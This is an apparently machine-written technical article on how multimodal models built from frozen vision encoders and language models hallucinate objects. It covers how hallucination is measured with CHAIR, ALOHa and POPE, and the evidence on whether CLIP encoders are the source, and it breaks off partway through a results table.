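# How frozen vision and language components carry hallucination errors into multimodal models

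## Building a multimodal model from frozen parts

Multimodal models take an image or a video together with some text and reply in text. Many of them combine two existing networks, a vision encoder, which turns pictures into lists of numbers, and a language model, which writes text. The builders join the two by training a smaller network called a connector. For some or all of that training, the two large networks stay frozen, meaning that their weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) do not change. The finished system can describe a photograph or answer questions about it, but it can also describe things that are not there. *MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which the paper's own system reports white tablecloths in a scene that has none and gets the position of the windows wrong.

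The tablecloths are an object hallucination, which occurs when a system names an object that the image does not contain, or confirms its presence when asked. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the model LLaVA, gives an example. Shown a photograph of a full refrigerator and asked whether there was strawberry-flavoured yogurt inside, LLaVA answered yes, although the refrigerator held yogurt and strawberries but no strawberry yogurt.

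An action hallucination occurs when a system describes an action or event that the image or video does not show. Liu and colleagues reproduce an answer that fits this definition, though they use it to compare how well models follow instructions. The picture shows a man ironing clothes on the back of a taxi, but an open-source system called OpenFlamingo replied that he was drying his clothes on the hood of his car. A miss is the opposite error, in which the system denies or leaves out something that the picture does contain. A miss is not a hallucination in the strict sense. The distinction matters because a system that answered no to every question would never hallucinate an object but would be useless. Two common measures of object hallucination are CHAIR, for captions, and POPE, for yes-or-no questions.

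### From pixels to a word

LLaVA has one of the simplest designs, so it is a good system to follow from end to end. The picture goes first to the vision encoder, which is the image half of CLIP. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained together so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors (lists of numbers). The image encoder divides the picture into small square patches and returns a feature vector for each, typically about a thousand numbers summarising the patch and its surroundings. The later LLaVA-1.5 takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels, and *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that it uses 576 vectors per picture, a grid of 24 by 24.

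The language model cannot use these vectors as they stand. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and its first step replaces each token with a vector called an embedding. The connector therefore has to turn image features into vectors of the same length as the embeddings. In LLaVA one matrix multiplication does it:

$$H_v = W Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ holds the encoder's features, $W$ is the matrix learned in training, and $H_v$ is a sequence of "visual tokens" that the language model processes like word embeddings.

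Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, fed images, video and audio to frozen language models and compared the vectors inside, layer by layer. The visual vectors stayed easy to tell apart from the text vectors throughout the network, which does not support the idea that the connector turns a picture into words describing it.

From this point the system works like an ordinary language model. The visual tokens and the tokens of the question pass together through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over the positions up to that point, takes the weighted average of their contents, and adds the result to the vector already there. Each layer has many attention heads, which perform this operation in parallel. Bi and colleagues found that the heads that put heavy weight on the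 image are concentrated in particular layers, and that their distribution differs between model families.

After the last layer the language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next. For an answer of $L$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_L$, the probability is a product:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}, \text{question}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

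So each token depends on the picture, the question and the words already written. The model outputs "tablecloths" when that combination makes the word probable, and the formula does not fix how much of the probability has to come from the picture. The encoder may have produced features that resemble white cloth, or it may have produced good features and the connector lost the distinction. The language model may also have continued a sentence about tables in the usual way, following its language prior, which is the probability it assigns to each possible next token from the text alone. The output does not show which of these happened.

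### Three kinds of connector

LLaVA's matrix is a projection layer, the simplest kind of connector. MiniGPT-4 also trains a single linear layer, and later systems often use two layers with a nonlinear step between them. A projection layer like LLaVA's gives every patch its own visual token, which makes the input long. In one dataset that Bi and colleagues used, the average input was about 650 tokens, 576 of them visual.

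A query transformer condenses the picture before the language model receives it. The best-known one is the Q-Former, a network of 188 million weights that Li, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *BLIP-2*. Its 32 learned vectors, called queries, use attention to collect information from the image features. A common CLIP encoder supplies 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and the Q-Former passes on 32 vectors of 768, less than a tenth of the volume. To teach the Q-Former what to pass on, Li and colleagues first trained it without a language model on three tasks at once: giving matching pictures and captions similar vectors, writing the caption from the picture, and judging whether a picture and a caption belong together. They then connected it to a frozen language model through a linear layer. They describe the Q-Former as an information bottleneck that keeps useful features and removes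 irrelevant ones. Relevance here means relevance to captions, and the language model never receives details that the queries leave out.

Adding a Q-Former to a linear layer may make little difference. MiniGPT-4 uses BLIP-2's Q-Former followed by its own linear layer. When Zhu and colleagues removed the Q-Former, accuracy fell from 58.2 to 56.9 on one question-answering test and rose from 32.2 to 33.4 on another.

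Gated cross-attention adds new layers between the frozen layers of the language model and leaves the model's input unchanged. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) first reduces each image or video to 64 visual tokens with a module called the Perceiver Resampler, which works much like the Q-Former. In each new layer, the text positions attend to these visual tokens. The layer multiplies the result by $\tanh(\alpha)$ before adding it to the main stream, where $\alpha$ is a trainable number that starts at zero. Since $\tanh(0) = 0$, the system initially behaves exactly like the original language model, and visual information affects it only as training moves $\alpha$ away from zero. This kind of connector can be large. In the largest Flamingo, 10.2 billion of the roughly 80 billion weights are trainable, which is more than the entire language model of the system that preceded it.

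That earlier system is confusingly named Frozen. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) kept a language model of 7 billion weights fixed and trained a vision encoder from scratch to feed it. A linear map turned the encoder's output into only two visual tokens per picture. Training uses gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the error. Gradients still passed back through every layer of the frozen language model to the encoder, but only the encoder's weights changed. In the same way, a projection layer in front of a frozen language model learns from that model's errors and adapts to it.

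| System | Stage | Vision encoder | Connector | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen (2021) | Single stage | Trained from scratch | Trained (linear map) | Frozen |
| Flamingo (2022) | Main training | Frozen | Trained (resampler, gated cross-attention) | Frozen |
| BLIP-2 (2023) | 1 | Frozen | Trained (Q-Former) | Not attached |
| BLIP-2 (2023) | 2 | Frozen | Trained (Q-Former, linear layer) | Frozen |
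| MiniGPT-4 (2023) | 1 and 2 | Frozen | Linear layer trained, borrowed Q-Former frozen | Frozen |
| LLaVA (2023) | 1 | Frozen | Trained (projection layer) | Frozen |
| LLaVA (2023) | 2 | Frozen | Trained (projection layer) | Trained |

The table covers only general training. Li and colleagues updated BLIP-2's vision encoder along with the Q-Former when they adapted the model to captioning or question answering. Alayrac and colleagues also unfroze Flamingo's vision encoder when they tuned the model for single tasks. A score reported for BLIP-2 may therefore come from a version with a fine-tuned vision encoder.

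### Why builders freeze the parts

The first reason to freeze components is to save money. Zhu and colleagues trained MiniGPT-4's linear layer on about 5 million image-text pairs in ten hours, using four A100 graphics processors. Their second stage, on some 3,500 carefully checked descriptions, took seven minutes on one A100. The largest BLIP-2 needed less than nine days on a single machine with sixteen A100s. Freezing can also save memory. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes a small Spanish-language model for cybersecurity whose encoder is frozen by default, partly because this halves the memory that training needs for intermediate results.

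The second reason to freeze the language model is that captioned images are much scarcer than plain text. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues had about three million captioned images, against the large web corpus behind their language model. When they also trained the language model's weights, accuracy on a question-answering test for which the system had no training fell from 29.5% to 24.0%. Alayrac and colleagues saw a similar drop when they updated the language model in a small version of Flamingo. Its overall score, an average across five benchmarks relative to the best published results, fell from 70.7 to 62.7. They call this catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from an old task as it trains on a new one. Freezing the language model protects its existing language skill.

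Both experiments trained on captions and web pages and measured general performance, not hallucination. They do not establish that updating a language model always damages it. When Liu and colleagues updated LLaVA's language model on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images, the system became much better at following instructions.

### What models of 2026 still freeze

Few vision-language models now keep both the encoder and the language model frozen throughout training. Most update the two together, according to *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which tests how far the older frozen approach can be taken. The experiment joins an encoder of 400 million weights to GLM-5.2, an open language model of 743 billion, and trains only a connector of 50 million, or about one in 15,000 of the combined weights.

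Freezing for part of the training, on the other hand, is routine. *Hierarchical Pre-Training of Vision Encoders with Large Language Model* (2026) describes a sequence it calls widely adopted, which trains the projection layer alone, then the projection layer and the language model, then everything. *AuroraEdge-V-2B* (2026), on a small model for edge devices, reports the same order. In both, the vision encoder stays frozen for one stage longer than the language model. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) skips the middle stage. It first trains the projection layer with the other two parts frozen, to preserve what they have already learned, and then updates all weights. *LoopVL* (2026) starts with the projection layer and adds the language model in its second stage.

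A few recent designs keep one part frozen for longer. VectraYX-Vision-1B trains its language model but by default keeps its encoder frozen throughout. While training its encoder, *Penguin-VL* (2026) freezes the language model and updates the encoder and projection layer, much as Frozen did five years earlier. Unusually, Penguin-VL's encoder started from the weights of a small language model instead of from CLIP.

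"Joint training" is therefore ambiguous. Broadly, it means training the assembled system on paired images and text, which can update only the connector and leave both large parts unchanged. In the narrow sense, the large parts are updated too. *Hierarchical Pre-Training of Vision Encoders with Large Language Model* uses the term both for a stage in which the encoder is still frozen and for the stage in which it is not. "Visual instruction tuning" is ambiguous in the same way. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the LLaVA-1.5 paper, notes that LLaVA updates the whole language model during this tuning, whereas InstructBLIP, a successor to BLIP-2, updates only its Q-Former. When a hallucination survives this tuning, neither system's vision encoder has been updated, and only LLaVA's language model has. The question of whether errors outlast joint training therefore means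 something different depending on which parts were updated.

BLIP-2 remains the reference design for the fully frozen approach, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, still presents it as the template. Much of the evidence on where hallucinations come from concerns models of BLIP-2's or LLaVA's generation. Their frozen parts make errors easier to trace because researchers can examine an unchanged encoder by itself.

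### What the builders warned of

Alayrac and colleagues state that their models "directly inherit" the weaknesses of the language models they are built on. They suspect that the language prior contributes to "occasional hallucinations and ungrounded guesses". Their examples include answers that are plausible from the text alone but wrong given the image. They could provoke similar answers by asking about something irrelevant to the image. They also show a third failure, which they consider more common, where the model answers even though the image does not settle the question.

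Tsimpoukelli and colleagues call the strength of the language model "a double-edged sword". They trained a second version of Frozen that received only blacked-out images. It answered 26.2% of the test questions correctly, against 29.5% for the version that received the pictures, so most of the score was achievable without seeing the images. Li and colleagues warn that BLIP-2 inherits the risks of language models through its frozen parts, and they list offensive language, social bias and leaks of private information. They do not list hallucinated objects, although they mention inaccurate knowledge from the language model as one cause of poor answers.

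Except for the blacked-out images, these are remarks from discussions of limitations, and no experiment isolating one part of the system supports them. They also disagree about the source of the errors, although MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA both used Vicuna as their language model. Zhu and colleagues present the tablecloths as a limitation that MiniGPT-4 inherits from language models. Liu and colleagues write that LLaVA inherits problems from both language models and vision encoders, but they attribute the strawberry yogurt error to perception. They suggest that LLaVA at times treats the image as a "bag of patches", picking up the right pieces but losing the relation between them.

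## How hallucinated objects are counted

The white tablecloths and the strawberry yogurt were single mistakes that a system's own builders noticed. To compare systems, researchers have to count such mistakes over many pictures, which they do in two main ways. They either let the system describe each picture freely and check the objects it names, or ask it about one object at a time. The two methods often rank systems differently.

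### Counting objects in captions

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) is the older measure. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, devised it for the captioning systems of the time, and it comes in two versions, one per object and one per sentence:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{named objects that are absent from the image}}{\text{all named objects}}$$

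$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences that name an absent object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

Lower scores are better for both CHAIR_i and CHAIR_s. One of the test pictures shows a woman on the phone, and a system called Neural Baby Talk captioned it "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". The caption names three objects (a person, a phone and a bench), but the picture has no bench, so CHAIR_i is 1/3. The only sentence contains a hallucination, so CHAIR_s is 1. A second system wrote the same caption without the bench and scored 0 on both. For the two captions together, CHAIR_i is 1/5 and CHAIR_s is 1/2. CIDEr, a standard score for resemblance to human captions, was higher for the caption with the bench (0.87 against 0.54). Results like this were the reason for inventing CHAIR.

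To decide what counts as an object, Rohrbach and colleagues used the 80 categories of MSCOCO (COCO), a large collection of photographs with labelled objects and human captions. A program looks up each word of the generated caption in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person, and it treats "hot dog" as a single term so that it does not count as a dog. An object counts as present if either the labels or the human captions include it. The method needs both sources because people call many things a table that COCO does not label as a "dining table", and their captions leave out much of what a picture contains. With only one source, CHAIR counted some objects as hallucinated when they were in the picture.

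The fixed list of 80 categories makes CHAIR repeatable, but CHAIR can't count hallucinated objects outside the list, such as MiniGPT-4's tablecloths. Its word matching also causes errors. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that CHAIR treats "toilet seat" as a mention of a chair, and a remark about a fruit display being inviting to shoppers as a mention of a person. In the paper's comparison with human judgement, about 9% of the hallucinations CHAIR reported were false alarms.

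CHAIR also doesn't penalize captions for leaving objects out. A system that named one correct object in one picture and answered "a natural scene" for all the others would get a perfect score. Real systems also score better when their captions are short, though the effect is milder. In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave one version of InstructBLIP two instructions with the same meaning. For "Describe the image." it wrote about 105 words on average and its CHAIR score was 0.151. For "Provide a description of the image." it wrote about 10 words and scored 0.037, a drop of three quarters in measured hallucination.

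### Widening the vocabulary

Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, replaced the word list with a language model. The model reads the generated caption and extracts the visible objects, including phrases such as "purple shirt", and does the same for the human reference captions. An object detector adds whatever it finds in the picture. A second network turns each phrase into a vector, and an algorithm pairs the caption's objects with the reference objects so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Each object's score is its similarity to its partner, and the caption's score is the lowest of these:

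$$\text{ALOHa} = \min_{c} \; \text{ALOHa}_o(c)$$

Here $c$ runs over the objects in the caption, and a low score indicates a hallucination. Unlike CHAIR, the measure is graded, so if the picture shows a dog, it penalizes "wolf" less than "potato". It also allows for hedged language and does not penalize "a fork or a knife" if either is present.

ALOHa finds hallucinated objects better than CHAIR on some captions and worse on others. Petryk and colleagues had experts mark the errors in a set of real captions. Where there was an error, ALOHa identified a hallucinated object 20.3% of the time and CHAIR 6.7%. Both figures are low partly because the experts also marked wrong verbs and relations, which neither measure is designed to find. On artificial captions where one object had been swapped for a similar one, and the objects went beyond COCO's categories, ALOHa scored 45.2% and CHAIR 14.4%.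 When the swaps stayed within COCO's categories, CHAIR scored 79.0% and ALOHa 40.0%, because every swapped word was on CHAIR's list.

ALOHa still needs reference captions, and it depends on a commercial language model that its owner can change or withdraw. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) describes another successor to CHAIR, OpenCHAIR, which also replaces the synonym list with a language model. OpenCHAIR covers a larger vocabulary, but Yan and colleagues found that its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.68, compared with 0.88 for CHAIR's scores on a different benchmark.

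### Asking yes or no

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) tests for object hallucination without using captions. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), a different group from the makers of BLIP-2, proposed it in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* after finding that CHAIR scores changed with the wording of the instruction. LLaVA's CHAIR_i rose from 10.5% to 18.8% when they asked for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption".

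POPE asks questions of the form "Is there a car in the image?" The standard version takes 500 COCO images and asks six questions about each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The present objects come straight from the labels. For the absent ones there are three methods of selection, and each gives a separate test, or split, of 3,000 questions:

- Random sampling draws from all the categories not labelled in the image.
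- Popular sampling takes the categories that are most frequent in the whole collection but absent from this image.
- Adversarial sampling takes the absent categories that most often appear alongside the objects in this image. For a photograph of a laid table without forks, it might ask about a fork.

The choice of absent objects follows from a pattern in the models' errors. In the captions of four models, between 42% and 55% of the hallucinated objects belonged to COCO's ten most frequent categories. In images with a dining table, 56% to 66% of them belonged to the ten categories that most often appear with one. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell as expected, from 88.7% on the random split to 81.4% on the popular split and 74.4% on the adversarial split. The questions about present objects are the same in all three splits, so nearly all of the drop comes from the model saying yes to absent objects.

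Li and colleagues also argued that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. Their evidence was that LLaVA's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 over four wordings of the question. This is weaker than it looks, because LLaVA answered yes to at least 95% of the questions in the standard wording. A system that always says yes has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives

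$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.667$$

LLaVA was close to that value throughout, so its score could change little. Yan and colleagues ran a harder test on 20 versions of nine models by negating the questions, which reversed the correct answers. Results on the original and negated questions correlated at only 0.36. Qwen-VL, an early open model from Alibaba, fell from 79.1% to 50.0% accuracy and answered no to almost every question. Part of the difference may come from trouble with negation rather than with seeing, but either way the score depends heavily on a model's preference for one answer.

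### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, so a hallucination and a miss lower it equally. Precision and recall make it possible to separate the two errors. Precision is the share of yes answers that are right, and recall is the share of present objects that the system says are present.

Suppose a balanced test asks about $N$ present and $N$ absent objects. With recall $R$, the system gives $RN$ correct yes answers. With precision $P$, these make up a fraction $P$ of all its yes answers, so the number of wrong ones is $RN(1-P)/P$. Dividing by the $N$ absent objects gives the rate of false affirmation:

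$$\text{share of absent objects affirmed} = \frac{R\,(1-P)}{P}$$

The share of present objects missed is simply $1-R$.

*Beyond Language Priors* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports precision and recall for LLaVA-1.5-7B and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a later Alibaba model. On the adversarial split, LLaVA has a precision of 0.721 and a recall of 0.911, so it answers yes for 0.911 × 0.279 / 0.721 ≈ 0.35 of the absent objects. Qwen has a precision of 0.940 and a recall of 0.778, so it answers yes for 0.778 × 0.060 / 0.940 ≈ 0.05 of them. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published figures.

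| Model | Split | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Absent objects affirmed, per 100 | Present objects missed, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Random | 0.885 | 0.867 | 0.910 | 14 | 9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Popular | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.905 | 18 | 10 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adversarial | 0.779 | 0.721 | 0.911 | 35 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Random | 0.884 | 0.987 | 0.778 | 1 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Popular | 0.875 | 0.965 | 0.778 | 3 | 22 |
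| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adversarial | 0.864 | 0.940 | 0.778 | 5 | 22 |

On the random split, the two models are equally accurate, with about 23 wrong answers in every 200. LLaVA's errors are mostly hallucinations, while nearly all of Qwen's are misses. F1, which POPE's designers chose as the main score, doesn't show which model hallucinates more. LLaVA scores higher on this split, 0.888 to 0.870, although it affirms about fourteen times as many absent objects. On the adversarial split, where the absent objects would fit the scene, LLaVA's false affirmations rise from 14 to 35 per 100 absent objects, while its misses stay the same.

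### Why captions and questions disagree

Kaul and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on 11 models. Their own measure, THRONE, uses a detailed description generated by each model. Small language models then classify whether the description implies that an object from each of COCO's 80 categories is present. The rank correlation between THRONE and POPE was 0.2, so a model's rank on one was a poor predictor of its rank on the other. With only 11 models, the exact figure is uncertain.

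Part of the explanation is that a system writing a caption can keep to the objects it has good evidence for, while a yes-or-no question forces it to decide about an object it might never have mentioned. The question also puts the object's name into the text. A tendency to say yes can therefore severely lower a POPE score without showing in a caption. Long captions, however, give the language prior more opportunities to introduce objects that are not in the image. Xu and colleagues suggest that short answers depend more on the image for this reason, which is plausible, but the scores alone do not establish it.

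Li and colleagues found that models' yes-or-no answers were consistent with their captions for individual objects. InstructBLIP answered no about 1,303 objects and had mentioned none of them in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered no about 1,445 and had mentioned five of them. The two measures can still rank models differently, because a model can answer yes about everything in its captions and also about many absent objects that it would never have mentioned.

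A remedy can also help more on one test than on the other. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on pairs of images that differ only by a small perturbation, chosen to flip the model's answer about an object. By the same calculation as above, its false "yes" answers on the adversarial split fell from 35 to 22 per 100, but the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell only from 50.8% to 49.4%.

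Kaul and colleagues got nearly the opposite result when they trained LLaVA-1.5 to list the present and absent objects before answering. The precision of its descriptions, averaged over categories, rose from 69.9% to 86.1%, while its F1 on POPE rose only from 86.1 to 86.7. The published precision and recall imply that false affirmations on POPE fell from about 20 to 10 per 100 while misses rose from 9 to 16, changes that largely offset each other in F1.

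Kaul and colleagues also object that POPE asks about too few absent objects, at most nine per image. When they asked each model about all 80 categories for each of 5,000 images, precision fell sharply, from 81.9% to 58.7% for LLaVA-1.5. They conclude that POPE severely underestimates hallucination, but part of the drop occurs because absent objects make up a larger share of the questions. A model that affirms every present object and 5% of absent ones has a precision of about 95% on a balanced test. On an image with 4 of the categories present and 76 absent, the same model gives 4 correct yes answers and about 4 wrong ones, so its precision is about 51%, even though its error rate per question is unchanged. The full test does give a better idea of how many false objects a model would affirm if asked about every category.

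*From Pixels to Prompts* notes that no single measure has become standard, and that researchers tend to report both CHAIR and POPE scores.

### Wrong labels and easy questions

POPE takes its correct answers from COCO's labels, and a fair number of these are wrong. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people check all 500 images. Where the official answer was yes, it was wrong for 9.3% of questions and ambiguous for another 13.8%. For example, a scooter was labeled as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. The no answers were more reliable, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous, usually because COCO's annotators had overlooked a small or half-hidden object.

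When a system correctly says that the mislabelled motorcycle is absent, its answer is counted as a miss, so the label errors inflate the number of misses. On the corrected labels, the misses of PaliGemma-3B, a small open model from Google, fell from about 23 to 13 per 100. Qwen2.5-VL's 22 misses probably include many of the same disputed cases, although Neuhaus and Hein did not test that model. The label errors also hide hallucinations, because a system that says the motorcycle is present is marked correct. On the random split, the corrected labels nearly doubled the number of false affirmations for most models.

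These changes reorder the models. When the labels were corrected, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 models by average F1, and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. On the corrected labels, the 26B model wrongly identifies about 14% of absent objects as present, compared with about 4% for the 78B model, so the model that hallucinated more had ranked higher on the original labels.

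Small error rates on POPE are the least trustworthy because some of its labels are wrong or ambiguous. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) examined 137 cases where PaliGemma had apparently hallucinated on POPE. The object was in the picture in 25.5% of them, and another 22.6% were ambiguous. Such cases could explain much of Qwen's rate of 5 false affirmations per 100 on the adversarial split, but not much of LLaVA's 35, because fewer than 10 in 100 of the "no" labels on that split are wrong or ambiguous.

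The same label errors limit how high a meaningful score can be. A system that answered every question correctly would still be marked wrong on 9.3% of the questions labelled yes and 1.7% of those labelled no. Its accuracy would be about 94.5% if its answers matched the labels in every ambiguous case, and about 90% if they matched in half of them. After Xu and colleagues' fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL scores between 87.7% and 91.6% on the three splits with the official labels. Further gains in this range may reflect a closer match to COCO's annotations as much as better vision. Some newer work, such as *Mask What Matters* (2026), uses the corrected labels for the COCO part of its tests.

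Many models now get more than 90% of both the present and the absent objects right, and correcting the labels does not make the questions harder. Augustin and colleagues therefore searched a web-scale image collection for pictures that models get wrong. Their program finds images where a model reports an object that a separate detector does not find, then retrieves similar photographs to check whether the error repeats. The resulting groups range from understandable errors, such as reporting a water cannon in pictures of fireboats, to odd ones, such as mistaking beads for a leopard.

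DASH-B is a benchmark of pictures that fooled two other models and that human checkers confirmed. Three open models correctly denied 96.0% of absent objects on POPE but only 48.6% on DASH-B. Its builders selected the images for their difficulty, so 48.6% is not the models' accuracy on ordinary photographs. The drop does show that a high POPE score is not evidence that object hallucination has been solved.

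### What a score for the whole system leaves open

CHAIR, ALOHa and POPE all score the finished text, which does not show whether the encoder, the connector or the language model caused an error. More accurate labels and harder pictures improve the count but do not identify which component caused an error.

Comparisons between systems that differ in one part are somewhat more informative. Augustin and colleagues took images that had led PaliGemma to report an absent object and tested them on three versions of LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5. These versions share a vision encoder but have different language models. On one set of the images, the version with Vicuna reported the absent object in 49% of cases, the one with Mistral in 31% and the one with Llama in 26%. The researchers also compared systems with the same language model and different encoders. Images that had caused this error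 in other models caused it 60% of the time in the system with a CLIP encoder and 43% of the time in the system with SigLIP, a later encoder of the same general type.

Replacing either the vision encoder or the language model changes the amount of hallucination, and neither result identifies one of them as the main source. The versions that hallucinated less were also less likely to say yes when an object was present (77% for SigLIP against 83% for CLIP), so some of the difference comes from a greater reluctance to say yes. Each combination also needs its own trained connector, so a swap never changes only one part. Finding out whether the encoder's features contained the information that an object was absent requires testing them directly, before the language model uses them.

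## The view that the vision encoder is the source

The case against the vision encoder starts from the design of the system. The language model has no access to the picture except through the encoder's features. Write $f(v)$ for the features that the encoder computes from a picture $v$. If two pictures have exactly the same features, every later step of the computation is also the same, so for any question $q$ and any answer $a$:

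$$f(v_1) = f(v_2) \;\Rightarrow\; p(a \mid v_1, q) = p(a \mid v_2, q)$$

Suppose the encoder gives the same features to a picture of a dog facing left and a picture of a dog facing right, and the system is asked which way each dog faces. Its answers come from the same distribution, so its chance of being correct is $p(\text{left})$ for the first picture and $p(\text{right})$ for the second. These add up to at most 1, so the system averages at most one correct answer out of two, no better than a coin toss. As long as the encoder stays frozen, no connector or language model can improve on this, regardless of its size or training time. LLaVA's strawberry yogurt error could have arisen this way if the encoder gave a refrigerator with strawberries and plain yogurt the same features as one with strawberry yogurt.

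Real encoders almost never produce identical features for different pictures, though, and the argument does not cover features that are only nearly identical. Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, give a small example (they are not the groups behind BLIP-2 and POPE):

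$$f(v_1) = (10, 11, 12), \qquad f(v_2) = (12, 11, 10)$$

The cosine similarity is 361/365, or about 0.989. But subtracting the first number from the third gives 2 for one picture and −2 for the other, so a network that learns this subtraction can tell the pictures apart without error. High similarity means only that the vectors differ by a small amount relative to their length. Whether the rest of the system detects that difference depends on what the connector and the language model have learned.

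### Picture pairs with nearly the same CLIP vector

In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues made the first systematic case that the encoder is at fault. They searched two large image collections for pairs of pictures that look different but have similar CLIP vectors. To find visual differences automatically, they used a second encoder, DINOv2, which learns from pictures without captions. A pair qualified if the cosine similarity was above 0.95 between its CLIP vectors and below 0.6 between its DINOv2 vectors.

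The MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns) benchmark consists of 150 of these "CLIP-blind pairs". Researchers identified a visible difference in each pair by hand and wrote simple questions about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right, or whether a butterfly's wings are open or closed. A system gets a point only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so guessing scores 25%.

Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision system of late 2023, solved 38.7% of the pairs and LLaVA-1.5 solved 24.7%. Every system except GPT-4V and Google's Gemini scored below chance. The human score is for single questions rather than pairs, but this explains little of the gap, because the volunteers must have answered both questions correctly in at least 91% of pairs. Tong and colleagues chose the pairs for their similar CLIP vectors, so the scores do not measure how often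 such failures occur on ordinary pictures.

To connect the failures to CLIP, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the questions into nine visual patterns, including orientation, counting, colour, text and viewpoint. They then tested CLIP alone on 15 pairs per pattern, where it had to match two pictures with two short descriptions. Larger and newer CLIP-type models improved clearly on only two patterns, colour and the state of objects, and the best model averaged 39.3%. Across the nine patterns, CLIP's scores correlated with LLaVA-1.5's at 0.87 and with InstructBLIP's at 0.71. They conclude that CLIP's weaknesses carry over to the systems built on it.

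A correlation over nine points is weak evidence. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.97 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 0.09 to 0.93 for InstructBLIP. The points are also noisy. Each pattern has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes a score by 6.67 percentage points, and *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting single patterns for this reason. On colour, for example, two versions of OpenAI's CLIP that take images of different sizes scored 53.3% and 20.0%.

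An alternative explanation is that some patterns are hard for any vision system. Bard and Gemini, two closed systems from Google, correlated with CLIP at 0.79 and 0.72, slightly higher than InstructBLIP, which is known to use a CLIP-type encoder. Tong and colleagues take Bard's correlation as a sign that closed systems share CLIP's limitations, but the same correlation would appear if orientation or small text were difficult for all models.

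Their more direct test was to interleave visual tokens from DINOv2 with those from CLIP and train LLaVA-1.5 on the combination. Its MMVP score rose from 24.7% to 28.0% (5 more pairs out of 150), and to 31.3% with larger pictures (10 more pairs). MMVP favours DINOv2 because it includes only pairs that DINOv2 separates. But adding MAE, an encoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures and played no role in selecting the pairs, brought the score to 27.3%, so the improvement is probably not due only to how the pairs were selected.

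On POPE, the same change raised LLaVA-1.5's score only from 85.9 to between 86.3 and 86.7. The added features helped much more with tasks such as judging orientation and counting than with object hallucination. CLIP also has advantages over DINOv2. When Tong and colleagues replaced CLIP entirely with DINOv2 in the original LLaVA, its MMVP score rose from 5.5% to 13.4%, but its score on a test of instruction following fell from 81.8 to 68.5.

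Later work shows that more training can reduce CLIP's weakness on these patterns. *un²CLIP* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP using an image generator and reports higher average scores on the nine patterns for several CLIP models.

### The same encoder in CLIP and in LLaVA

Li and colleagues replied to the argument about similar vectors by testing one frozen encoder in two settings. Their main benchmark, What'sUp, consists of photographs of household objects in controlled positions, such as a dog to the left or right of a table. CLIP had to choose between two captions for each picture, while LLaVA-1.5 answered a question about it. For one set of left/right pairs, the average similarity of the CLIP vectors exceeded 0.99, well above the threshold for MMVP.

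| Test | CLIP, single pictures right (%) | CLIP, both right (%) | LLaVA-1.5, single pictures right (%) | LLaVA-1.5, both right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp A, left/right | 49.0 | 1.9 | 99.0 | 98.1 |
| What'sUp A, on/under | 61.7 | 23.3 | 80.1 | 60.2 |
| What'sUp B, left/right | 54.9 | 10.8 | 100 | 100 |
| What'sUp B, front/behind | 51.5 | 7.8 | 98.5 | 97.1 |
| MMVP | 54.7 | 14.0 | 61.7 | 25.3 |
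| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |

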